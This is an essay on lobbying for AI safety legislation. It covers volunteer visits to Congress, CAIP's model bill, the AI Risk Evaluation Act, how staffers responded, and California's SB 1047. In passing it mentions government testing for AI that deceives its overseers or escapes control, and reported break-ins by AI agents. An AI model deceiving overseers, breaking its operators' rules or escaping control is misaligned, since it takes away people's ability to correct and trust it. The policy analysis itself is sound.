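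Volunteers do not appear in these reports, because the Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid. Even an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over a three-month period. An organization could bring sixty unpaid constituents to the Capitol, and its report for that quarter would list only the employees who met both conditions. Members of Congress do not have to publish their meetings either. The best record of which offices PauseCon reached is probably still De Simone's schedule, corrected for the meetings that were moved or canceled.

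## What the visitors asked for

In 2023, visitors to Congress mostly wanted to inform staffers and try out ideas on them. By April 2026, volunteers were asking for a treaty to halt frontier AI development. Much of this change occurred because different groups were visiting. De Simone was already arguing for a pause in congressional offices in 2024, and CAIP, which wanted domestic regulation, closed in 2025.

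### Testing ideas in 2023

In March 2023, Akash began working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, and helped it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. This led Akash to think about licensing, under which a developer would need the government's permission to build or release a frontier model. Akash wondered which part of the government should issue the licenses and what information it would need, and then how policymakers would react. Akash met with staffers partly to find out.

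According to Akash and hath, Akash's impression was that Congress had no settled views on AI policy and that many people there wanted to learn. Akash thought that simply exposing staffers to the ideas repeatedly was useful, because they had about a hundred other priorities. A reader objected that advocates for those other priorities were also repeating themselves to staffers, and that Akash's relationship-building was more valuable.

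Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licensing, in an outline released on September 8, 2023. According to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), a law firm's summary, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have had to register with an independent oversight body. No evidence shows that visits from AI safety advocates led to the proposal. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but by May 2025 the senators had not turned the one-page outline into a bill, so advocates of licensing had no bill text to ask offices to support.

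### CAIP's model bill

CAIP wrote its own bill, the Responsible AI Act, and published it in April 2024 as model legislation, a full text that a member of Congress could introduce or borrow from. Green-Lowe and a colleague, Jakub Kraus, had met more than 50 staffers while still drafting it, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. A revision in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on a government bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans.

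The main requirement was that developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems let private auditors assess the risk of catastrophe. A small new government office would check whether each audit was accurate and complete, and could block the model's deployment if it was not satisfied. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but because they do so voluntarily, they can limit what the evaluators see. Green-Lowe complains that most evaluations cover a preview version instead of the model that customers will get, and that many are rushed. Auditors could more easily insist on full access if a poor audit could stop the release. The developer would presumably still pay the auditor, though, so a lot would depend on the government office, which CAIP wanted to give special powers to recruit technical experts.

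The bill's liability rules covered catastrophes that a model's developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user had all contributed to. Each would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could recover the full damages from any one of them. A developer could not escape liability by leaving the risky part of the work to a small company with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Groups of people could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages, which would exclude nearly all ordinary lawsuits. Green-Lowe wanted liability as well as audits because a company always knows things about its model that regulators don't, and has more reason to act on them if a disaster would cost it money. This seems right for disasters that the company and some of the people harmed survive, but it does little about extinction.

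The bill would also require wholesalers to report sales of at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, and the largest data centers to meet cybersecurity standards and verify their customers' identities. The government could intervene immediately if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

CAIP made much smaller requests as well. It endorsed about a dozen existing bills, including one that would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories selling synthetic DNA to check their customers. It also submitted 15 proposals to add AI safety measures to the annual defense and spending bills.

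### A treaty, a statement and a ban

PauseCon's volunteers first asked the office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI development, and asked the member to acknowledge publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Their third, more moderate request was to support the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

A public statement is the easiest of these for a member to grant, because it needs no votes, money or cooperation from a committee. The treaty is harder, partly because the president's administration would negotiate it. A member who supports a treaty can speak for it, press the administration or hold a hearing, but cannot start the talks.

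De Simone's guide for PauseAI gives a milder example, in which the visitor asks a representative to cosponsor a bill requiring third-party evaluations of every AI system above a certain level of capability. If there is no suitable bill, the visitor can ask the representative to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. The example is much closer to CAIP's position than to the requests at PauseCon.

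De Simone concentrated on a treaty because CAIP and the Center for AI Safety worked mostly on domestic regulation, which meant PauseAI US could add more by persuading offices that international cooperation was necessary and possible.

ControlAI seeks a ban on superintelligence, which is narrower than a halt to frontier AI because companies could presumably keep improving models that stayed below that level. But someone would have to decide in advance which projects were likely to exceed it. ControlAI declines to support policies that do not address the risk of extinction, and gives data center moratoriums as an example.

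Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* has its own three requests. The visitor asks the office to get a classified briefing on AI risks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and a policy briefing from ControlAI. The visitor then asks for a ban on superintelligence under the authority of the national security agencies, and for a treaty that an international body would enforce by monitoring the supply of chips. It is sensible to ask a junior staffer for a briefing, because the staffer may be able to arrange one without committing the member to anything. The briefings also let a volunteer with half an hour refer the office to professionals.

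### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it.

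Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). No one could release an advanced system without meeting these obligations, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Government testers would try to get around the model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", which include deceiving the people in charge, helping a foreign adversary build weapons, and loss of control. The definition of loss of control covers any system that breaks its operators' rules or does something they did not intend, which is broad enough to include some chatbots in ordinary use.

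The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would cover standards, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also have to propose ways, including nationalization, to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

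*Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* (MacKenzie), an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill as requiring developers to submit systems for testing before deployment. But under the bill's text, a company that took part and supplied everything the department requested could release a model even if the tests went badly, whereas CAIP's model bill would have let officials block the release.

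#### A message or a serious regulation?

At PauseCon, some people called the Act a messaging bill, one that members introduce to take a public position without expecting it to pass. Others considered it solid regulation that would make AI companies more transparent. The New Jersey attendee had mixed feelings but thought it was probably worth promoting either way, and raised it in the meeting with Representative Norcross's office. Norcross could not have cosponsored a Senate bill, so the request was in effect for public support or a House version.

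The attendee did not record either side's reasons, but the bill's text supports both views to some extent. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog that follows security legislation, points out that the bill provides no new money. Without any, a department would have difficulty building a classified testing program in 90 days. The mention of nationalization also makes the bill easy to attack and is unlikely to attract Republicans who favor light regulation. But the duty to hand over model weights and the daily fines are far more than symbolic. The post calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, though the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation.

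The sponsors presented the bill as a transparency measure. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, describes a program to track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The bill itself also covers extinction, the volunteers' main concern. It would have the department help Congress determine whether AI systems could threaten humanity's existence.

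The Act has made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), on the same security blog, suggested that her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

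In September the sponsors urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on the Act, citing recent break-ins by AI agents, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley was also out of step with much of the Republican Party and with the White House. It followed a hearing at which he promoted a different bill, on liability for attacks by AI agents. There is no sign that the committee had acted on the Act by early December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, named three other bills as the serious proposals on frontier AI.

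The Act was a real attempt at regulation, but it had poor prospects. Volunteers who wanted companies to disclose more had good reason to support it, while those who wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model would have needed another law afterwards.

### Requests for particular committees

PauseAI US prepared further requests for members of certain committees. Volunteers would ask members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House's committee on China to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty. They would ask members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They would also ask members of Senate Commerce to push for a full Senate vote on the Risk Evaluation Act.

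This division was sensible because a committee can hold a hearing even when it has no bill to pass. A hearing lets witnesses put the case on the record, and members who are unsure about a treaty can still agree to hear about one. The request for a floor vote was more ambitious, since the committee would normally have to approve the bill first.

The New Jersey volunteers' representatives were in the minority, so they could ask a chair for a hearing but not schedule one. The volunteers relied instead on the treaty and the public statement, which they could raise with any office. The same committee requests would be much more useful to them from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

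### The largest request or a passable bill

CAIP and PauseAI US disagreed about what to ask for first. In Green-Lowe's experience, proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory audits led to further meetings with more senior staff. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but saw nothing CAIP could do to bring one about. Green-Lowe believed any binding rule for American developers was already at the edge of what Congress would discuss. When a reader asked what might make a moratorium acceptable, Green-Lowe guessed it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War.

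Green-Lowe also argued that CAIP's bill would help people who wanted a pause. If the government decided to halt AI development tomorrow, it would first have to find out who owned the chips, hire experts and agree on which models counted as advanced. This could take months. Under CAIP's bill, officials would already have begun that work.

De Simone was more optimistic about asking for a pause directly. After speaking with 16 offices in 2024, De Simone reported that they were more receptive than one might expect to the idea that people could lose control of AI, and occasionally even to a pause. Because the wording mattered, De Simone called a pause "pro-safe innovation" and compared it to the rules for aviation and nuclear power. A reader of Green-Lowe's post also argued for frankness, writing that advocates who gain access by never saying what they mean will be ignored when they finally say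 it.

Part of the disagreement arises because the people asking are in different positions. CAIP's employees needed offices to invite them back and let them edit bills, so a request that ended a meeting early hurt their work. A volunteer visiting as a constituent has less to lose, because the office will probably be polite anyway and the volunteer may not return for months. So it makes sense for volunteers to start with the largest request and for professionals to bring a bill. A volunteer who says that AI could kill everyone and then asks only for more transparency may also leave the staffer wondering how serious the danger is.

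The smaller requests did not succeed, which weakens the case for starting small. Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass the model bill in any particular year, but wanted it ready for when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress act. Green-Lowe believed advocates had wasted such a moment in spring 2023, when public warnings about AI alarmed Congress but advocates had no concrete policy to offer. That is a good reason to write a detailed bill, but volunteers can carry one and still ask for the treaty first. PauseAI US did roughly this with the Risk Evaluation Act.

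### "Treaty" or "multilateral agreement"

The term "multilateral agreement," which Connor Leahy advised using, has practical advantages over "treaty" as well as a different tone. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, which is more than the 60 votes most legislation needs in the Senate. Presidents also make international agreements without submitting them as treaties, so the broader term leaves an easier route open. It also suits meetings with representatives, who have no vote on ratifying a treaty.

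The word "treaty" implies a binding commitment, whereas a "multilateral agreement" could be a vague declaration that doesn't stop anyone from building anything. Even Torres's cheat sheet, which draws on ControlAI's material, tells visitors to ask for an "international treaty".

### The objection about China

The most obvious objection to a pause is that China would carry on and take the lead. Leahy told the PauseCon volunteers that a staffer had asked whether they were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy had answered that it would obviously be foolish for the United States to pause alone, and that it should negotiate with China as it did with the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

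PauseAI US gave volunteers a longer version of this reply. They could say that China would not want to lose control of AI either and has said so publicly, that bitter enemies have made arms agreements before, and that other countries could check compliance because advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Torres adds that a treaty could be conditional, taking effect only when enough countries have joined, so no country has to stop first.

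De Simone tries to change how staffers think about the AI race, arguing that winning it is worth nothing because superintelligence would destroy its builder along with everyone else. De Simone considers it more like a "doomsday device" than a weapon that gives an advantage to the first country to build it.

Green-Lowe makes a more careful argument, though for audits. If China sees the danger and acts responsibly, which Green-Lowe gives a moderate chance, it is in America's interest to do the same. Audits would hand the future to China only if two unlikely things were both true: reckless development produced an AI that happened to share its creators' values, and China was so close behind that waiting three more weeks to test a model let it overtake the United States. Green-Lowe also expected CAIP's security rules for data centers to widen the American lead by making it harder for China to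 obtain American technology.

This argument does not apply to a long pause. A three-week delay would rarely decide the race, but a halt of several years by the United States alone would give China time to catch up. The case for such a halt would rest almost entirely on the claim that nobody can control superintelligence, and a staffer who doubts that claim has good reason to worry about China. The visitors therefore ask for an agreement that binds both countries.

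Such an agreement depends heavily on verification. Neither government would want to cheat if both were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but one that thought it had even a modest chance of controlling the technology might be tempted to build it in secret, and would suspect its rival of doing the same. Each would need to detect a violation early enough to respond. De Simone tells offices that the governments could do this by tracking chips, detecting large training runs and having the chips report how they are used.

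These methods are plausible, but in their short replies the visitors made them sound more ready than they are. Controlling the supply of new chips does not reveal where existing ones are. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a secret project needs fewer chips and becomes harder to find. In 2025, according to Green-Lowe, the US government had no list of the country's data centers, so it could hardly have shown China that it was complying.

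China's intentions are also uncertain. In the September 2026 post that Solender reported, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. That is Trump's account of Xi's position, but a staffer could cite it against the volunteers' claim that China shares their fear. The volunteers would do better to say that negotiators could find out what China would accept, and that better chip tracking would be useful whatever the answer.

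## How staffers responded

Staffers were already asking about China in 2023, when Akash met 50 to 70 of them, mostly in junior legislative posts. Akash's account of those meetings and the New Jersey attendee's account of PauseCon are the two fullest first-hand descriptions of how congressional offices react to people worried about catastrophic risk from AI. Neither writer was a typical volunteer. Akash worked for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and did not visit as anyone's constituent, so those meetings were a forerunner of the lobby days. The attendee volunteered at PauseCon but works on AI risk for a living.

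### Curious staffers in 2023

Akash went to Washington on personal initiative, with approval from CAIS. Beforehand, Akash consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of them thought talking to Congress was important and neglected but were unsure how to do it. Several were strongly in favor, and one prominent person told Akash not to go.

The short mass email that produced the meetings mentioned CAIS, described its work in a bullet point or two, and noted that Akash was helping to answer a government request for comments. Akash doubts that an email about any other subject would have got so many replies. Staffers knew that AI was important but had been too busy to learn about it.

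Akash began meetings by offering to take questions, but staffers usually wanted to hear from Akash first. Many then asked about the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies were building frontier AI. Others asked what to do about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation. Akash and hath report that a lot of staffers readily accepted that AI could threaten global security, though Akash had expected some to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some were already worried about something like Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

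But Akash had made this easier for staffers by including superintelligence and loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely making them the main point. Akash later thought these two risks deserved more emphasis. The account is therefore good evidence that staffers in 2023 would discuss the dangers of AI, but weaker evidence that they would have accepted the message PauseCon's volunteers brought.

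Concerned staffers were glad that someone else was thinking about extinction, but they seldom planned to work on it themselves or expected their member to. In about 10% of offices, the member was considering introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. That would be five to seven offices if Akash met with each office only once, and the legislation was not necessarily about catastrophic risk. Akash also met two members of Congress through staffers, and counted about four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill. Akash thinks that finding such allies was probably most of what the trip achieved.

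Many staffers asked whether Akash had draft legislation for the licensing idea. Akash had none, but would bring some another time, along with business cards and a one-page summary. One reader of the account explained that staffers get annoyed when visitors bring them an unfamiliar problem and expect them to come up with the solution. British legislators can react the same way. García Martínez recalls one who interrupted an explanation to ask what a single parliamentarian could do about it.

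Akash later thought that visitors no longer needed to persuade offices that AI mattered to national security, and should instead bring draft text or requests for particular agencies and explain exactly how an AI system could escape its developers' control. But many offices still lacked basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe, who in December 2024 met with at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked Green-Lowe for material explaining what a data center is.

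A few visitors would have met someone far better informed. Wagstaff (2025), a computer scientist, describes working in the Senate as one of six AI specialists who began a fellowship in 2023. The job included analyzing AI bills, developing ideas for new ones, and meeting constituents, companies and federal agencies to "capture their priorities and concerns". A visitor who met a fellow could have a technical conversation and perhaps influence a draft bill, but Congress has 535 offices, so most visitors would not have met one.

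### Five offices at PauseCon

The New Jersey attendee visited the offices of Menendez, Booker, Kim, Norcross and Escobar, and got a meeting in all of them except Booker's. The attendee thought the staffers asked good questions. One asked about the attendee's "timelines", meaning how soon very powerful AI might arrive, and the attendee cited AI 2027, a set of forecasts. Another asked how PauseAI US engaged with the AI companies. Officially, it doesn't, because it thinks people who work with the companies are too vulnerable to industry influence. The attendee took over and drew on conversations with other people in AI safety.

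These questions suggest the staffers were paying attention, since someone who only wanted the meeting to end would have had little reason to ask them. They also suggest the attendee's meetings went better than most volunteers' would have. A parent or student who had learned the subject mainly at Sunday's workshop could have given the official answer about the companies but might have struggled with a follow-up question.

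Norcross's office sent two staffers instead of one, which the attendee hoped meant they were intrigued, though one of them may have been new and learning the job. A couple of other New Jersey volunteers reported a good meeting with their own representative's office, which gave them a possible lead on at least two more offices. The attendee also saw a young volunteer who had been visibly shaking come out of a meeting proud and delighted. The volunteer's reaction is a good reason to hold lobby days, but it is very little evidence of what the office thought.

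### Hostile staffers and Republican offices

All five of these offices belong to Democrats. There is no known detailed first-hand account of a volunteer's meeting with a Republican office. De Simone deliberately met offices of both parties in 2024 and reported that many had not heard of loss of control, but did not describe the parties' reactions separately. Blair's account of lobbying in Pittsburgh does not identify the representative.

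Accounts of meetings that went badly are also scarce, and some are second-hand. Connor Leahy told the volunteers that the staffer in his story about China was famously rude. The staffer reportedly answered "huh" to the idea of a negotiated deal. The New Jersey attendee wrote this down after hearing it from Leahy, and both of them favor such a deal. Leahy is also the US director of ControlAI and has much more practice at answering hostile questions than a volunteer on a first visit.

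A LessWrong reader described a friend's meetings with staffers on behalf of an organization. One staffer nodded for 20 minutes without asking any questions, then promised to take the friend's remarks into account. Another said that the United States had to innovate as much as possible, and that safety measures that got in the way were not a priority. The friend had also learned to avoid talking about weapons and arms races, because some staffers who had heard about AI in those terms became less worried about catastrophe and more eager to outcompete China.

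Green-Lowe got the same lack of response as the friend, but only when proposing a ban or pause. The staffers may have been silent because they rejected the idea, or because they did not know what an office could do with it.

Members of Congress are sometimes blunter with reporters than their staffers are with visitors. The 2024 Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes both leaders of the House AI Task Force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the chair, called licenses for frontier AI "the wrong path" and thought skepticism about them was spreading. He had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, said people might be right to be scared of frontier models, but he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Neither was answering a volunteer, and both may have changed their minds since. But Lieu's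 objection resembles what staffers had told Akash a year earlier, when they asked to see a bill.

Republican offices may also have fewer people who can judge technical claims. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that Congress lacks technical talent, "especially on the right". Republican staffers could therefore rely more on whichever visitor came last, or be more inclined to follow the party's leaders. Akash warns against assuming too much about either party, because both are divided on AI, and notes that Ronald Reagan championed arms control talks.

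### The trouble with politeness

The main problem with nearly all of this evidence is that staffers are supposed to be nice to people. Akash thought the 2023 meetings had gone well, but added that no staffer would tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time or had lowered their opinion of AI safety. The New Jersey attendee similarly said of PauseCon that staffers are hard to read and that making visitors feel heard is part of their job. ControlAI has found British parliamentarians and their staff similarly polite, but its post links to Akash's account and uses very close wording, so it may not be an independent observation.

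Even frank feedback can be wrong. When ControlAI showed its campaign statement to some British staffers and members of Parliament, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, according to García Martínez, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement. García Martínez now asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and wants much more evidence before changing a core message than a detail. This is sensible, but a campaigner could use the same story to ignore any criticism. Campaigns that kept an unpopular slogan and failed are also much less likely to publish their lessons.

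Visitors can partly avoid the problem by asking about facts instead of reactions. PauseAI's guide suggests asking about the member's positions on AI and main priorities for the session. A staffer can answer such questions politely and still tell the visitor something useful.

In *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* (2026), Blair writes that the first staffer he met was already worried about extinction from AI and had been urging "the boss" to take it more seriously. The member kept replying that constituents would have to show that it was a top priority for them. Blair found this encouraging, because a local coalition is meant to show exactly that. His story is the best evidence in any of these accounts that constituents can provide something a sympathetic staffer cannot. But the member's answer may also have been a polite refusal. Few voters in any district are likely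 to put extinction from AI above prices or health care, so a member who waits for that may never have to act.

### What staffers say when nobody is lobbying them

A volunteer team at AI Safety Camp, a research program, tried to find out whether contact from constituents influences legislators. The team spoke with ten current and former congressional staffers, did about 50 hours of research, and wrote up the results in late 2023 or early 2024.

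The team found that staffers generally agreed contact can matter in the right circumstances, especially when the member is undecided, but disagreed about how much. Several described ways to pass a compelling personal message to their superiors outside the usual mail reports, so a constituent's story could reach more senior people than a junior staffer's rank would suggest. Otherwise, offices treat messages mostly as data on what constituents want and rarely as arguments to weigh. The team therefore recommended making a single clear request that a junior staffer could easily summarize for the boss.

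The write-up does not give the ten staffers' parties or offices, or explain how the team found them. It also mixes their views with quotations from published research, so readers often cannot tell how many of the ten agreed with a point. One staffer regretted that people had to fly across the country to be heard but said that visiting "really does have more of an effect". This staffer could be one of the ten or someone in an older study.

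The published surveys that the team collected had similar results. In 2010, 97% of staffers thought that a constituent's visit would have "some" or "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker. But "some" could mean very little, and staffers have good reason to say that constituents matter. The team also cites two experiments, which are stronger evidence because they measured votes. Phone calls from constituents made state legislators in Michigan 12% more likely to support a bill, and emails made those in New Hampshire 20% more likely to vote as requested. However, neither experiment tested visits, and state legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do. The review also cites a dissertation that tested several factors that might make contact more effective and found mostly no effect.

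The ten conversations were not specifically about AI. They support the claim that an office may take a constituent's visit into account, but they cannot show how an office reacts when the constituent asks it to help stop the development of a technology.

### What a response costs the office

A better way to judge a meeting is by what the office did and how much time, trust or political risk that required. An office that doesn't care about AI can still thank a visitor, but is unlikely to share an unfinished bill. Akash and ControlAI both looked for what they called tangible signals, such as introductions. The table extends their idea, starting with the responses that require the least from an office.

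| Response | Main cost to the office | Reported examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks and friendly attention | Half an hour of a staffer's time | Most of the meetings |
| Good questions, or a second staffer in the room | Slightly more attention | Akash's meetings; PauseCon |
| A longer second meeting, or a request for advice | Repeated staff time | Blair; Green-Lowe |
| Introductions to colleagues or the member | The staffer's credibility with them | Akash; possibly the New Jersey volunteers |
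| Sharing a draft or accepting edits to it | Trust, and some control over the text | Akash; Green-Lowe |
| A public statement by the member | Criticism from opponents and industry | ControlAI, in Britain |
| Cosponsoring or introducing a bill | Responsibility for a specific policy | None from a volunteer's visit |

By this measure, the reported responses to PauseCon are near the bottom. The offices gave volunteers their time and asked questions, and one may have offered leads to other offices. Blair did somewhat better, getting a longer second meeting, but says it had not yet produced a law or a public statement. A minority of Akash's meetings reached the level of shared drafts.

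CAIP got further than any of the volunteers. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted its edits to bills they were preparing, and several invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual spending and defense bills. Three offices also quoted CAIP in press releases about bills it had endorsed. These quotes are public, but they are weak evidence of influence because an office promoting a bill usually welcomes support. Green-Lowe describes the offices that accepted edits as relatively senior but does not name them, saying that would break Washington's norms. The reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the claim without the names.

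Staffers often asked CAIP what another group thought of its policy. Most offices want to support only bills that can pass, so a staffer who asks this is at least considering whether the proposal could pass, while one who asks what a language model is may just be curious.

The order in the table is only approximate. For some members, cosponsoring a bill that nobody expects to pass may be less risky than saying in public that AI could kill everyone. How much a response means also depends on who gives it. Leahy's rude staffer committed to almost nothing by saying "huh", but since this staffer apparently had no habit of being polite, the remark may mean more than warm thanks from someone else.

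Even when a staffer's response took effort, the visit may not have caused it. Blair's first staffer was worried before Blair arrived, and the offices that told Akash about their legislative plans already had those plans. Visitors may mostly be finding sympathetic offices rather than changing minds, which is still useful because allies cannot easily help until someone finds them.

### Do the open doors belong to weak offices?

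The reader who complained that Akash had ignored committees also argued that a fifth of the members of Congress hold more than 80% of the power, and that the half with the least power are the easiest to meet. According to this reader, those members' staffers see as many visitors as possible and make them all feel heard, partly so that voters won't notice how little influence the member has. The reader added that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen. On this view, someone who emails widely and meets whoever replies will have many pleasant conversations in offices with little influence.

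The percentages are guesses, and the reader admitted to being unsure how power was currently divided. But the argument is serious, and some of Green-Lowe's evidence supports it. Congress spent much of two years writing two reports on AI. Many staffers worked hard to get a full assessment of catastrophic risk into them, but whoever controlled the final text did not share their concern. In the finished reports, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

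The objection applies less to constituents. An office meets them because of where they live, so they can get meetings with the offices of powerful members as well as weak ones. Volunteers from many states should reach both, though they will still mostly meet junior staff. Paid advocates can choose offices with influence over AI, as De Simone and CAIP did.

Legislators with little influence can also be useful in numbers. ControlAI struggled to get its first ten or so British supporters. Once it had 40 to 50, they began introducing it to colleagues, who found it easier to join because people they trusted already had. Congress could work similarly if the aim is to make a position respectable. Having many supporters would help much less with a bill, because a committee chair can ignore those who are not on the committee.

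### Can clumsy visitors do harm?

Akash's critic tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, did badly at it, and thinks socially inept newcomers are a serious problem there. The critic advises newcomers to visit first and let people already working there judge whether they are suited to the work. Akash heard similar fears from others and thought them reasonable. An alarmist or badly informed visitor might make a staffer less willing to meet the next person who is worried about AI, even one with a good bill.

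Akash nevertheless thought that people in AI policy were too dismissive of newcomers and should offer advice and specific warnings instead of general discouragement. In the comments below the dialogue with hath, Akash added that the AI safety community probably still put too much into research and too little into talking to policymakers. Staying away also has a drawback, because companies send lobbyists regardless.

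Akash also advised visitors to have an answer ready when a staffer asks what they want to talk about, to be curious about the staffer's views, and to recognize when they don't know something. Akash suggested that they rehearse with policymakers they already know, ask for blunt criticism, and start with meetings where less is at stake. García Martínez likewise compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which nobody learns from books. This is less encouraging for volunteers than for professionals, because someone who lobbies two days a year gets very little practice.

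The AI Safety Camp team found no source claiming that personal messages from constituents do more harm than good, although it suspected that form emails might. None of the accounts from Washington describes a visit that clearly damaged the cause. But a staffer who left with a worse opinion of AI safety would probably have been too polite to mention it, so visitors would rarely have known of such harm to report it. Pairing newcomers with experienced lobbyists would reduce the risk and give the group a second opinion on how the meeting went.

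## Visits to legislators in Sacramento and Albany

State legislatures have done more about frontier AI than Congress has. California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law on it while the Risk Evaluation Act sat in a congressional committee. California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Volunteers who wanted to influence a law had good reason to go to Sacramento, Albany or Springfield. However, no volunteer lobby day on any of these four bills has come to light, whether by PauseAI groups, Encode's students or parents. Some volunteers may well have visited their own legislators without leaving a public record. The known campaigns relied on phone calls, letters, petitions and publicity, and nearly everyone known to have addressed legislators in person spoke for an organization.

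### A conversation before SB 1047

The best-documented visit by someone who was not a lobbyist took place before SB 1047 was introduced. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, says that someone asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. She had not known that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive to the senator's office. A few months later she heard that the senator had taken her words to heart and was thinking about how to help.

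The blog presents this as part of the story behind SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote. The anecdote is second-hand and told partly as a joke, and Wiener had other sources. The same post quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. But the timing was good, because Wiener was still deciding whether to take up the subject and no opponents had yet organized against his bill.

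Companies also tried to reach legislators early. In September 2023 Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that technology lobbyists were talking with interested legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before any AI bills had been introduced there. Wiener published an outline of his bill that month to invite comments, but he later said that he received few until the following spring. A volunteer who visited before then would have had much less competition for his attention.

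### What SB 1047 required

Wiener described the bill to an Assembly committee on June 18, 2024, according to a transcript from the California news organization CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Before training and before release, developers would have to check for a concrete risk of catastrophic harm, such as help with a biological weapon or damage of more than $500 million. They would then have to reduce any such risk, and be able to shut the model down.

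Only the state's attorney general could sue under the bill, and Wiener said that could happen only if a catastrophe had occurred and the developer had not done the required evaluation. He had refused requests to add licensing, private lawsuits and automatic liability for harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers buying enough computing power to train such a model, and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a new state body would oversee the development of these models.

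A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in each chamber before it reaches the governor. Visitors can try to influence its text before a committee meets and to win support before the floor vote.

### Who came to the hearings

At a typical committee hearing, each side gets two main witnesses, who speak for about two minutes each. Anyone else in the room may then come to the microphone and give a name, an affiliation and a position. This suits volunteers because they need no appointment and little expertise. According to the CalMatters transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on April 2, 2024, a nurse from San Francisco opposed a health data bill in one short sentence without naming an organization. When SB 1047 came up next, the chair, Thomas Umberg, said that a number of people in the audience wished to testify and that everyone physically present could state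 a position. Some of them may have been volunteers.

The table shows how many people lined up at three later hearings, based on CalMatters transcripts. It leaves out the main witnesses. Opponents include people who would oppose the bill unless it was amended.

| Hearing | Bill | In favor | Against | Named no organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18, 2024, Assembly Privacy | SB 1047 | 4 | 10 | 1, against |
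| July 2, 2024, Assembly Judiciary | SB 1047 | 6 | 11 | None |
| July 16, 2025, Assembly Privacy | SB 53 | 7 | 3 | None |

Chris Nicholson, who had worked on machine learning and strongly opposed SB 1047, was the only person who named no organization. The supporters spoke for the bill's sponsors, a union, and groups such as Consumer Watchdog, while most of the opponents spoke for business associations.

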